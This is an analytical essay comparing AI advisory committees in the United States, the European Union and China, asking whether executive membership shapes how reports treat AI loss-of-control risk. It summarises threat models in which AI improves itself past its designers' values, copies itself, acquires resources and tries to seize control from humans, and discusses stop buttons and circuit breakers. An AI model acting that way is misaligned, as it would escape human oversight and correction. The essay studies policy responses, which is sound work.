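The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do, a rule that many other countries lack. The government must also try to prevent special interests and the official who appoints the members from improperly influencing the advice. On a plain reading, the Act would stop an official from filling an AI commission with technology executives.

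Courts have read the balance requirement more loosely, because they judge balance against the committee's task. In 1982 President Reagan asked a large group of business executives to find savings in federal programmes. Anti-hunger groups sued, arguing that nobody on the executive committee spoke for people who depended on food aid. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1983, holding that executives suited the committee's job of applying business methods to government costs. A president who asks for advice on winning in AI could defend a roster of AI executives the same way.

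Judges also disagree about whether they can apply the rule. In a 1989 case about a committee on food safety, one appeals judge thought the law gave courts no usable standard for deciding which points of view a committee needs. Another thought courts could enforce it, and a third found the committee balanced enough. The same difficulty applies to an AI panel, because the law does not rank the groups it might need, including safety researchers, small businesses, artists, unions and people who think the subject is hype.

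Even a clear breach of the rule may have little effect. In 2020 a judge found that a policing commission made up entirely of law-enforcement officials had broken it, but the government could still publish the commission's report with a notice about the violation. The act does not cover a task force of legislators, and the homeland security secretary may exempt that department's committees from it.

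The ruling that suspended Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s vaccine appointments shows that the act can sometimes do more. NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat* attributes that decision to Kennedy's failure to follow proper procedure. Vaccine advice directly affects patients and doctors, so it is easier to find someone with a right to sue. It would be harder to show who suffers a concrete injury when an AI committee leaves a risk out of its report.

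The act does not protect most committees from closure either. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that the Trump administration has ended more than 100 panels that advised science agencies and made the remaining ones less open and less independent.

### The science council of 2026

In March 2026 Trump appointed the first 13 members of his President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (White House, 2026) lists their names, and *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) gives their jobs. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and the investor Marc Andreessen. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the president's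 science adviser, co-chair the council.

Twelve of the council's 13 members come from business. The other is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In Trump's first term, Taylor notes, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Under other recent presidents, too, companies usually sent their heads of research.

AI developers hold a much smaller part of that majority. Meta, Google and Nvidia account for three seats (23%), almost the same share as on NAIAC. The wide count adds a fourth (31%) because Andreessen sits on Meta's board. The others lead companies in fields such as chips, computers, nuclear power and cryptocurrency. Many of them would gain if AI companies bought more electricity and hardware, so they have an interest in fast growth even though rules on testing models would not apply to them.

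Goldman (2026) points out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Both have warned in public that AI could threaten humanity, and both run companies that compete with Meta and Google. The first 13 members also include nobody from Anthropic and nobody known mainly for AI safety research. These absences could reflect a dislike of warnings about AI, personal quarrels, or rivalry among companies. The council may have up to 24 members, so later appointments could fill some of these gaps.

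The order that set up the council requires members to have "diverse perspectives", according to *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) by AERA, an association of education researchers. Choosing members from different industries may be enough to meet this requirement. The White House wants the council to focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, but none of the first 13 members is a trade unionist. Sacks said the aim was to make sure America "leads—and wins" in AI.

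Three of the members have advised on AI before, under different instructions. Catz sat on Schmidt's commission, which called for safeguards against automatic escalation. Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, belonged to the Homeland Security board, which asked developers in its framework to test for dangerous capabilities. All three may have paid little attention to those passages, so their earlier service does not show what they believe, only that executives will put their names to such measures when the task calls for them.

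The council received its most relevant AI assignment in October 2026, when the White House's new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", commissioned a report on AI risk from it, according to Gold. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the task force has also told AI companies to report incidents in which their systems misbehave. A council made up almost entirely of executives will therefore write the report on risk. If it analyses loss of control seriously, the mandate will again have mattered more than the members' jobs. Otherwise, critics will have stronger evidence than France gave them, because this time the government asked for a report on risk.

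## European Union: what changed between a draft and the final text

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI left more evidence of its drafting than the American security commission did. It published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019, and several participants have described the arguments that took place between the two.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the group in June 2018. It asked for voluntary guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, followed by recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Members had six months to write the first draft of the guidelines and three more to revise it.

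### Who sat in the group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members, 51 of whom appear in the list at the end of its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The table classifies those 51 by the same rules as the main count.

| Affiliation | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 2 | 4% | Google, IBM |
| Other business | 22 | 43% | Airbus, Bayer, SAP, trade associations |
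| Academia | 17 | 33% | Professors of computer science, law and philosophy |
| Civil society | 8 | 16% | Consumer groups, trade unions, the digital-rights group Access Now |
| Government | 2 | 4% | France's cybersecurity agency, the EU's fundamental rights agency |

Business held 47% of these seats, a smaller share than in France or Canada. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted industry representatives as half of the 52 members (26) and found only four experts in ethics.

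The developers had more access than their 4% share suggests. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl ran DigitalEurope, a lobby association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP was represented three times, by its own employee, by DigitalEurope, and by the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The same article notes that Access Now, which criticised the industry's dominance of the group, also took money from technology companies.

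Jaan Tallinn's listed affiliation describes him poorly. Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype, has spent much of his fortune on AI safety research. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and two of its researchers also advised the group, according to CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019). But the members' list gives only his investment company, so the main count puts him under other business, with the lobbyists. The wide count would class him as an AI developer because he owned shares in DeepMind until Google bought it in 2014.

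### What happened to the longer-term concerns

In the draft, the chapter on ethical principles ended with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that poses as a human, scoring citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". Members added a note that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. In a second note, they called the last area "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

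The longer-term part covered artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The High-Level Expert Group thought all three very unlikely in the near future but potentially very harmful. In a footnote, the members wrote that a system designing a more powerful successor, which then designs another, might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that each generation keeps the goals of the last.

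That footnote is barely enough to give the draft a 2 on the treatment scale. It describes misalignment more fully than loss of control, but people are not in a position to correct a system that rebuilds itself unsupervised. The members proposed spending resources on reducing uncertainty about long-term risks, which is too general a response for a 3.

Members rewrote most of these passages before April:

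| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the critical concerns | First chapter, before the requirements for AI systems | Last section, after the assessment list |
| Self-improving AI | Footnote on how it could lose alignment | Explanation cut |
| General AI and superintelligence | General AI named in the main text as a possible severe harm | Both named in a footnote, which adds that many people find such concerns unrealistic |
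| Response to long-term risks | Spend resources on reducing uncertainty | Assess the topics regularly |
| Scoring of citizens by government | "Never" to be systematic | Allowed with a clear justification and proportionate measures |
| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to resolve them | If no acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form |
| Stopping a system | Is there a "stop button"? | Is there a stop button or safe way to abort, and does it hand control to a person? |

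The final version scores 1. The group's members still thought long-term concerns might be serious enough to review regularly, so Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they reported that the section had disappeared. But the final version no longer explained why anyone thought an advanced system might depart from what its designers intended.

The question about stop buttons became more precise over the same months, which shows that members were willing to discuss control of systems that companies were already selling. According to the Commission's page on the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, organisations then tried out the assessment list until December 2019, and the group turned it into a self-assessment tool in July 2020. The list has no question about a system that might resist being stopped.

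Both versions warn that autonomous weapons could create situations in which people give up almost all control and nobody deals with malfunctions. As with the American security commission, weapons get a separate score. It is 2 in both texts because the members backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position but added no proposal of their own.

### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented Europe's universities in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He worked on them with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online clothes shop Zalando. After several workshops they proposed four: autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger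 said industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document.

The published texts support part of this account. Neither contains the phrase "red lines", so if members deleted it, they did so before either text was published. However, the four uses Metzinger listed match the first four "critical concerns" in the December draft almost exactly. The group seems to have kept his subjects but replaced his prohibitions with a milder heading.

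One prohibition survived into the draft. In a passage on citizens' rights, members wrote that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring, but that sentence was gone by April.

Metzinger's complaint that nothing in the final text was non-negotiable is too strong, though. After public comments, members added a passage on trade-offs that calls some rights, such as human dignity, absolute. Metzinger partly acknowledged this on a slide for a European Parliament event on 19 March 2019, writing that no non-negotiable red lines remained but that there could be situations without any ethically acceptable trade-off (Metzinger 2019). Under the new passage, a company should stop in such a situation, but the company decides whether it is in one, a choice that a list of banned uses would not have left.

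None of the four red lines was about AI that people cannot stop, although the one on autonomous weapons came close. Even if industry did defeat the red lines, that would explain little about how the group treated loss of control.

### Who wanted the cuts

Metzinger made his accusations public as soon as the guidelines came out. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text of its kind in the world. He described the wider pattern as "ethics washing". Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) explains the term as companies encouraging debates about ethics to delay binding rules.

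Two other people support parts of Metzinger's account. Pachl said that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. DigitalEurope declined to comment, so the public record has no reply from Bonefeld-Dahl. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines that the group did not use. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his judgement that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Häggström was not a member of the group, so he can confirm that it turned down their wording but not who opposed it.

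Klöver and Fanta's own reporting suggests that the pressure to remove the long-term risks came from academics rather than industry. They write that the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Floridi had recently agreed to join an ethics board at Google, which critics might count as a tie to industry. But he had argued in print since 2016 that fears of superintelligent machines were far-fetched, so he needed no prompting from a company. Many researchers who study bias and surveillance also think that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. A commission with more professors could therefore have more members who hold this view.

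Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, gives a similar account of the dispute in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She writes that general AI and artificial moral agents caused more discussion than any other subject, and that members debated them until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing but disagreed about whether these technologies were such a risk. On this and other highly controversial points, she adds, opinions often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". The more than 500 people and organisations that commented on the draft were just as divided.

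Smuha had helped run the process and defends it throughout her article, so she had a reason to play down a split between industry and everyone else. Metzinger had lost the argument, which gave him a reason to emphasise the split. His slide on the missing red lines dates from the second day of the group's last meeting, so he did not come up with the complaint afterwards. The two accounts may also be compatible. Industry may have led the opposition to red lines while academics led the opposition to the long-term section, and Smuha mentions general AI but not red lines in her remark about stakeholder groups.

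Other members were happier with the result. Andrea Renda, who worked for a think tank in Brussels, called the guidelines "extremely ambitious" in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and praised the plan to test them in practice. The Commission welcomed the guidelines on the day they appeared and encouraged companies to follow them.

The group's rules made a determined minority powerful. Members had to adopt the text by consensus if they could, and anyone could refuse to sign and write a dissent. In a group like this, a few members willing to resign may have more influence than a larger number with a mild preference. All the members signed, after agreeing to a statement that they did not necessarily support every sentence.

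The two drafts show that members fought over loss of control and that the sceptics mostly got their wording, but not whether a different group would have kept the original. Replacing the executives with more academics might have kept the red lines but still lost the footnote on self-improving AI. Without Tallinn and Metzinger, the subject might never have reached the draft. The EU case is better evidence that informed members raise a report's score above 0 than anything from Canada or the United States, where such members seem to have made little difference.

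### The ban that came back

In June 2019, three months after finishing the guidelines, the same group published its policy recommendations. This time it included a red line, calling for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. Pachl, the consumer advocate, had shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist she had accused of removing the red lines. The change of task probably helped, because a ban is out of place in voluntary advice to companies but is a normal thing to ask of a legislature.

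The Commission did not adopt everything its advisers wanted. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh found the proposals in its February 2020 White Paper on AI disappointing, as they wrote in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*. Introducing their article, the newspaper asked whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf. Even so, the AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring and several other uses, and its fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

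Loss of control entered the Act through a requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks". The requirement remained in the law despite France's late push for voluntary codes. The Act's explanatory introduction lists examples of these risks, and legislators repeated the Bletchley Declaration's wording on control and alignment there.

The Act left the details to a code of practice. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. Most came from universities and non-profit organisations, and none could have a financial interest in a company that the code would cover. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. The chairs wrote successive drafts, and nearly a thousand participants, including the developers, commented on them.

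The final code, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among four risks that developers who sign must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, signatories must test it for these risks and decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. A commission's report with the same content would score 3. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused.

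The chairs' independence was not the only difference from 2019, since the task and the date had changed as well. The law required the chairs to deal with systemic risks, and by 2025 they had far more evidence than the 2019 group. The AI Office also knew Bengio's views when it chose him. This time, discrimination became less prominent as the chairs revised the code. In November 2024 they listed both loss of control and large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers only had to consider, and civil society groups protested.

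## China: expert committees under party direction

In China, ministries choose the experts who advise them on AI, the Communist Party sets the general line, and the public sees little of the discussion among them. By contrast, members of the EU's expert group could refuse to sign its guidelines, and some complained to journalists about how colleagues had changed the text. Companies have few seats on China's main policy committees and could hardly block a subject that party leaders wanted to discuss. If reports leave out loss of control because of executives' influence, one would expect Chinese experts to have written about it early and at length.

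### Two committees under the science ministry

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI development plan in 2017. The science ministry announced the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee that November, at a meeting to start carrying out the plan. The committee therefore advised on the plan's projects but did not write the plan, though some members may have helped prepare it.

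*Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 27 people. Seventeen are academicians (scientists elected to one of China's two national academies), three are researchers, two are professors and five come from industry. Business held 19% of the seats, far less than in France or Canada. The true share is probably a little higher, because academicians can also work in industry. Wu Manqing, a radar engineer counted as an academician, was an executive at a state-owned defence electronics company.

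Four of the five industry members worked for Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the voice-recognition company iFlytek. The ministry had just chosen the same four companies as its AI "national team" and given each a field to develop, such as self-driving cars for Baidu, according to the South China Morning Post's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*. These members were advising on a plan that their companies were helping to carry out, so they had an interest in its expansion. The committee has no known public report to score. CSET found press coverage of only one other event that all its members attended, a work conference in February 2019.

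In March 2019 the ministry set up a smaller body, the New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, to recommend policy on governing AI. Its chair was Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing who also sat on the strategic committee. New America's *Translation* (2019) names seven members:

| Member | Employer in 2019 | Main count |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan, chair | Tsinghua University | Academia |
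| Li Renhan | Shanghai University | Academia |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University | Academia |
| Gao Qiqi | East China University of Political Science and Law | Academia |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Academia |
| Zhou Bowen | JD.com, an online retailer | Other business |
| Yin Qi | Megvii, a facial-recognition company | Other business |

Two of the seven (29%) came from business, compared with 47% of the EU's expert group. Neither worked for a company that trains general-purpose models.

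A count made in 2019 puts Zhou in business, but one made today puts him in academia because he now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2024 he argued publicly that researchers urgently needed to put more effort into safety, though neither classification indicates when he came to hold that view.

Companies are better represented where ministries want technical standards or promotion abroad. In 2024 the industry ministry set up an AI standards committee whose 41 members include executives of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). The founder of Alibaba's cloud business became chief expert of another new committee that year, and The Star's *Wuzhen Summit* (2024) linked that committee's creation to China's wish for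 a larger role in shaping AI worldwide.

### What the principles and norms say about human control

Xue's committee published eight principles in June 2019, two months after the EU group finished its guidelines. The members wrote that AI systems should become steadily more transparent, reliable and controllable. They also called for research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" but did not say what those risks were. They never mentioned people losing control of AI, so the principles score 0 on the treatment scale. The EU's final guidelines, written by a group with many more business members, score 1.

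The gap was probably not due to ignorance. Three weeks earlier the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, had published its own principles, which encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence. Zeng had helped write those principles. Either his colleagues on the national committee did not want such language or the ministry preferred something vaguer, and no public record shows which.

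A year later Xue said more AI companies had adopted internal policies based on the principles but needed to do more, especially to protect users' privacy (Dou 2020, *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*).

The committee went further in its next text, the norms translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Members wrote that people must have the right to stop an AI system at any time, and added, "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

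That sentence seems to be about users' control over the AI services they use, although on its own it reads like a response to the fear of runaway systems. It follows a list of users' rights to accept or refuse an AI service and to leave it when they wish. The members did not describe how a system might escape control, and they told readers neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. The norms have no means of enforcement. They score 1, like the American homeland-security framework, which also asked for safeguards without explaining the danger.

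### How loss of control entered official texts

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. A promise of AI *anquan* can therefore refer to runaway systems, hackers or politically forbidden answers from a chatbot. China's first binding rules on AI, from 2021 and 2022, were mostly about online content. Party leaders had said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thinks they were mainly concerned with national security and China's hold over the technology. The French report also uses "control" to mean a country's hold over the technology.

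In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included the 2021 committee's demand that AI remain under human control. China signed the Bletchley Declaration a few weeks later.

The party leadership returned to AI safety at its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In their decision, leaders promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". They did not say what AI might do, so the decision scores 0. Sheehan sees a clue to what they meant in where the promise appears, among measures against natural disasters, unsafe food and biological threats. AI-generated content is covered in a different section. Later commentary was less consistent. An official explanation of the decision covered jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's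 Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

Two months after the plenum, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, known as TC260, described the danger of losing control of AI more plainly than any French, Canadian or British advisory commission had. The last of the 26 risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is that AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans".

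The framework's remedy is much weaker than its description of the risk. A table pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, but the only one listed for this risk is a general measure that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields should have efficient emergency controls. The same measure is meant to address AI's effects on the "traditional social order". An emergency control in a power station would do little about a model that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. The framework scores 2 because the drafters treated the risk as real but proposed nothing specific to it.

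At most two of TC260's ten broader governance measures, those on supply chains and on training safety specialists, concern competitiveness, compared with about half of the French commission's recommendations. TC260 writes cybersecurity standards, so it would be expected to list dangers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the revision of the framework. TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released the revised version in September 2025. Lin (2025) writes in a state newspaper article, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, that the government drafted it with research organisations and "leading enterprises". Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei.

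The drafters put loss of control first in a new appendix of principles. They wrote that people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These proposals are specific enough for a 3. China Daily quoted a commentary for the regulator's website in which Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

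Companies that build advanced AI therefore helped produce the Chinese text with the highest score. They may have supplied only technical detail, and the framework is not binding, so agreeing to it required little of them. It may soon require more. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 had a draft list of standards ready four months after the framework's first version, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the revision came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

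A one-click control also runs into the problem of recalling released models, which France's commission overlooked, because many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models. The drafters acknowledged that open models could spread flaws and help criminals, but they proposed only stronger assessment to deal with the spread of flaws.

Party leaders became more explicit about AI's risks after the first framework. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that this was his first known reference to that risk for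 AI in particular. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, but did not explain how people might lose control, so the speech scores 1.

Most of the speech is about other things, including open-source AI, economic growth and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 also strongly emphasises industry. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan's technology provisions describe measures to coordinate computing centres better and widen the use of cloud services.

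| Text | Issued by | Treatment of loss of control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principles, 2019 | Expert committee | AI should be controllable; future risks unnamed | 0 |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Expert committee | AI "always under human control", with a right to stop it | 1 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Government | The same demand | 1 |
| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Party leadership | Oversight of AI safety, with the danger unnamed | 0 |
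| Safety framework, 2024 | TC260 | AI might copy itself and seize control; general emergency measures | 2 |
| Revised framework, 2025 | TC260 and the computer emergency centre | Circuit breakers and one-click control | 3 |
| Speech in Shanghai, 2026 | Xi Jinping | Names the risk and asks for early-warning systems | 1 |

The scores of the four texts by expert bodies rise each time, from 0 in 2019 to 3 in 2025. Evidence about advanced AI grew a great deal in those years, so the Chinese scores fit an explanation based on dates better than the American ones did. They fit the membership argument badly, because a committee with five academics among its seven members wrote the lowest-scoring text, while Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the highest-scoring one.

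### The safety association launched in Paris

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. They presented it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes.

The association is a network of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies under the industry ministry, but no companies.

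The counting rules classify all of these institutions as academic, which is misleading for at least the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own large language models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a developer, a government-supported institute and a commercial operation that may also have to judge its competitors' models. One of the ministry's research bodies mainly supports industry and coordinates several associations, including the national semiconductor association.

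The people behind CnAISDA include some of China's best-known voices on extreme risks. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) name Xue, Zeng and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. They also name Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, who announced its launch.

At the launch, the association presented a six-point document that calls for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks" and for a way to curb the spread of dangerous models. The document scores 1 because it does not describe how people could lose control of AI.

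Since then the association has mostly represented China in discussions abroad. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. The association did not test models itself, though several member institutions did. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat.

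Its clearest action so far was to reissue a set of voluntary safety commitments at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed an earlier version through an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the new version included slightly more on preventing extreme risks, but that DeepSeek, whose models had drawn worldwide attention that January, was not among the signatories. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments had fulfilled them.

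By the 2026 conference, the member institutions had divided the work more clearly. Graylin and colleagues write that researchers in Shanghai are building tools to test advanced models, while those at Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute define the risks to test for. They found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has any legal right to examine other companies' models before release, a weakness it shares with Britain's institute.

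### Scientists, party control or diplomacy

Specialists disagree about why Chinese leaders began to talk about losing control of AI. Scientists may have convinced them. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who sat on the 2017 strategic committee, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on AI that repeatedly improves itself. He and his co-authors warned that without countermeasures, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao had also taught the Politburo about AI at a study session. In 2023 Yao and Xue co-wrote a paper on extreme risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Zeng signed the statement on extinction risk and briefed the UN Security Council.

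In July 2024, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, also publicly urged China to set up a safety institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. The association appeared seven months later. Zhang, too, is hard to classify by employer. He spent 16 years as an executive at Microsoft and was then president of Baidu until 2019, before becoming a professor, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang*.

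Scientists are better placed to persuade the government in China than in the United States. Sheehan writes that academics tend to fill official advisory bodies, while Chinese business leaders have less ability or desire to shape public debate. The best documentary evidence of influence is that Xue's committee wrote a demand for human control in 2021 and Xi adopted it two years later.

None of this proves that the warnings changed leaders' minds. Gao's Politburo session was in 2018, three years before his paper, so it is not evidence that he gave leaders that warning there. The plenum's decision came only a few weeks after Yao and Zhang's appeal, and party officials spend months drafting such documents. The scientists also did not all agree. Gao was by then describing human-level general AI as a distant prospect, so leaders could have found eminent scientists to support several positions.

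Another explanation is that China's leaders were interested in control long before anyone warned them about runaway AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces Chinese AI policy since 2017 to competing wishes for control and growth. AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control, so a warning that many Western politicians found far-fetched may have sounded familiar to Chinese leaders.

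Officials' understanding of control supports this reading. Arcesati notes that the Chinese word for "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) states that even *shikong*, the more specific term for loss of control, had no established definition for AI in Chinese literature. Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He also found that Chinese developers generally treated safety as obeying the rules, and that few prioritized loss of control.

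Paul Triolo, Graylin's co-author, attended the same conference and thought the thinking had changed a great deal. He called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". The two men may simply have spoken to different people, Graylin to regulators and companies and Triolo to safety researchers. Censorship concerns also cannot explain everything in the official texts. TC260's description of AI that copies itself and seeks power closely resembles international research on loss of control and is not needed for censorship.

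The wording could also serve diplomacy. Chinese officials have often worried that other countries would shut them out of international rule-making, and signing the Bletchley Declaration kept China involved. CnAISDA fits this explanation especially well, because its website appeared only in English and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese models now compete closely with American ones, so leaders have more reason to show foreign customers and governments that China shares their concerns.

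The July 2026 speech also had a foreign audience. The day before the conference opened, 29 countries had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was based in Shanghai and included no major Western democracy. China was also preparing for talks with the United States on AI safety. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China had announced the talks as a formal result of a summit, but the American government had issued no matching statement.

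Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for the safety frameworks. TC260 published both with English translations, but the government released the revised one at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting that would have drawn a bigger foreign audience. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this, and from the standards that followed, that the main audience was Chinese officials and developers. They also judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, a concern similar to the American commissions' fear of falling behind China.

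The explanations are compatible, and each fits some texts better than others. Scientists are the most likely source of the technical detail in TC260's first framework. Leaders' interest in control helps explain why official reviewers kept that detail, and diplomacy explains much of CnAISDA's design.

A list of members can add little to this, because the state selects almost everything outsiders see. It appoints the experts, guides the drafting and can decline to publish the result. Outsiders usually see only summaries of leaders' remarks at Politburo study sessions. TC260's acknowledgements show which organisations helped with the revised framework, but not who proposed the circuit breakers or whether Alibaba and Huawei objected. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews about CnAISDA but could not establish which part of the government had backed it.

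## Many countries at once: does the share of executives predict the treatment of risk?

Local circumstances such as Canada's 30-day deadline, China's party line or a French prime minister's wish for an industrial plan might explain individual reports, but they matter less in a comparison of many bodies. Researchers have been comparing large numbers of national AI strategies for several years, but nearly all of them studied the texts without recording who wrote them.

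### What the large text studies counted

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for a national AI strategy in 205 countries and found one in 95. They coded 74 strategies they could read in English, noting which goals, methods and principles appeared in each and copying the words that supported each coding decision.

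| Element | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Governments agree far more about research and ambition than about rights or security. The main results don't cover loss of control or authorship. The method also can't measure how seriously a government took a subject, because it gives one sentence about ethics the same weight as a chapter. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", the charge Thomas Metzinger made after the EU's expert group finished its guidelines.

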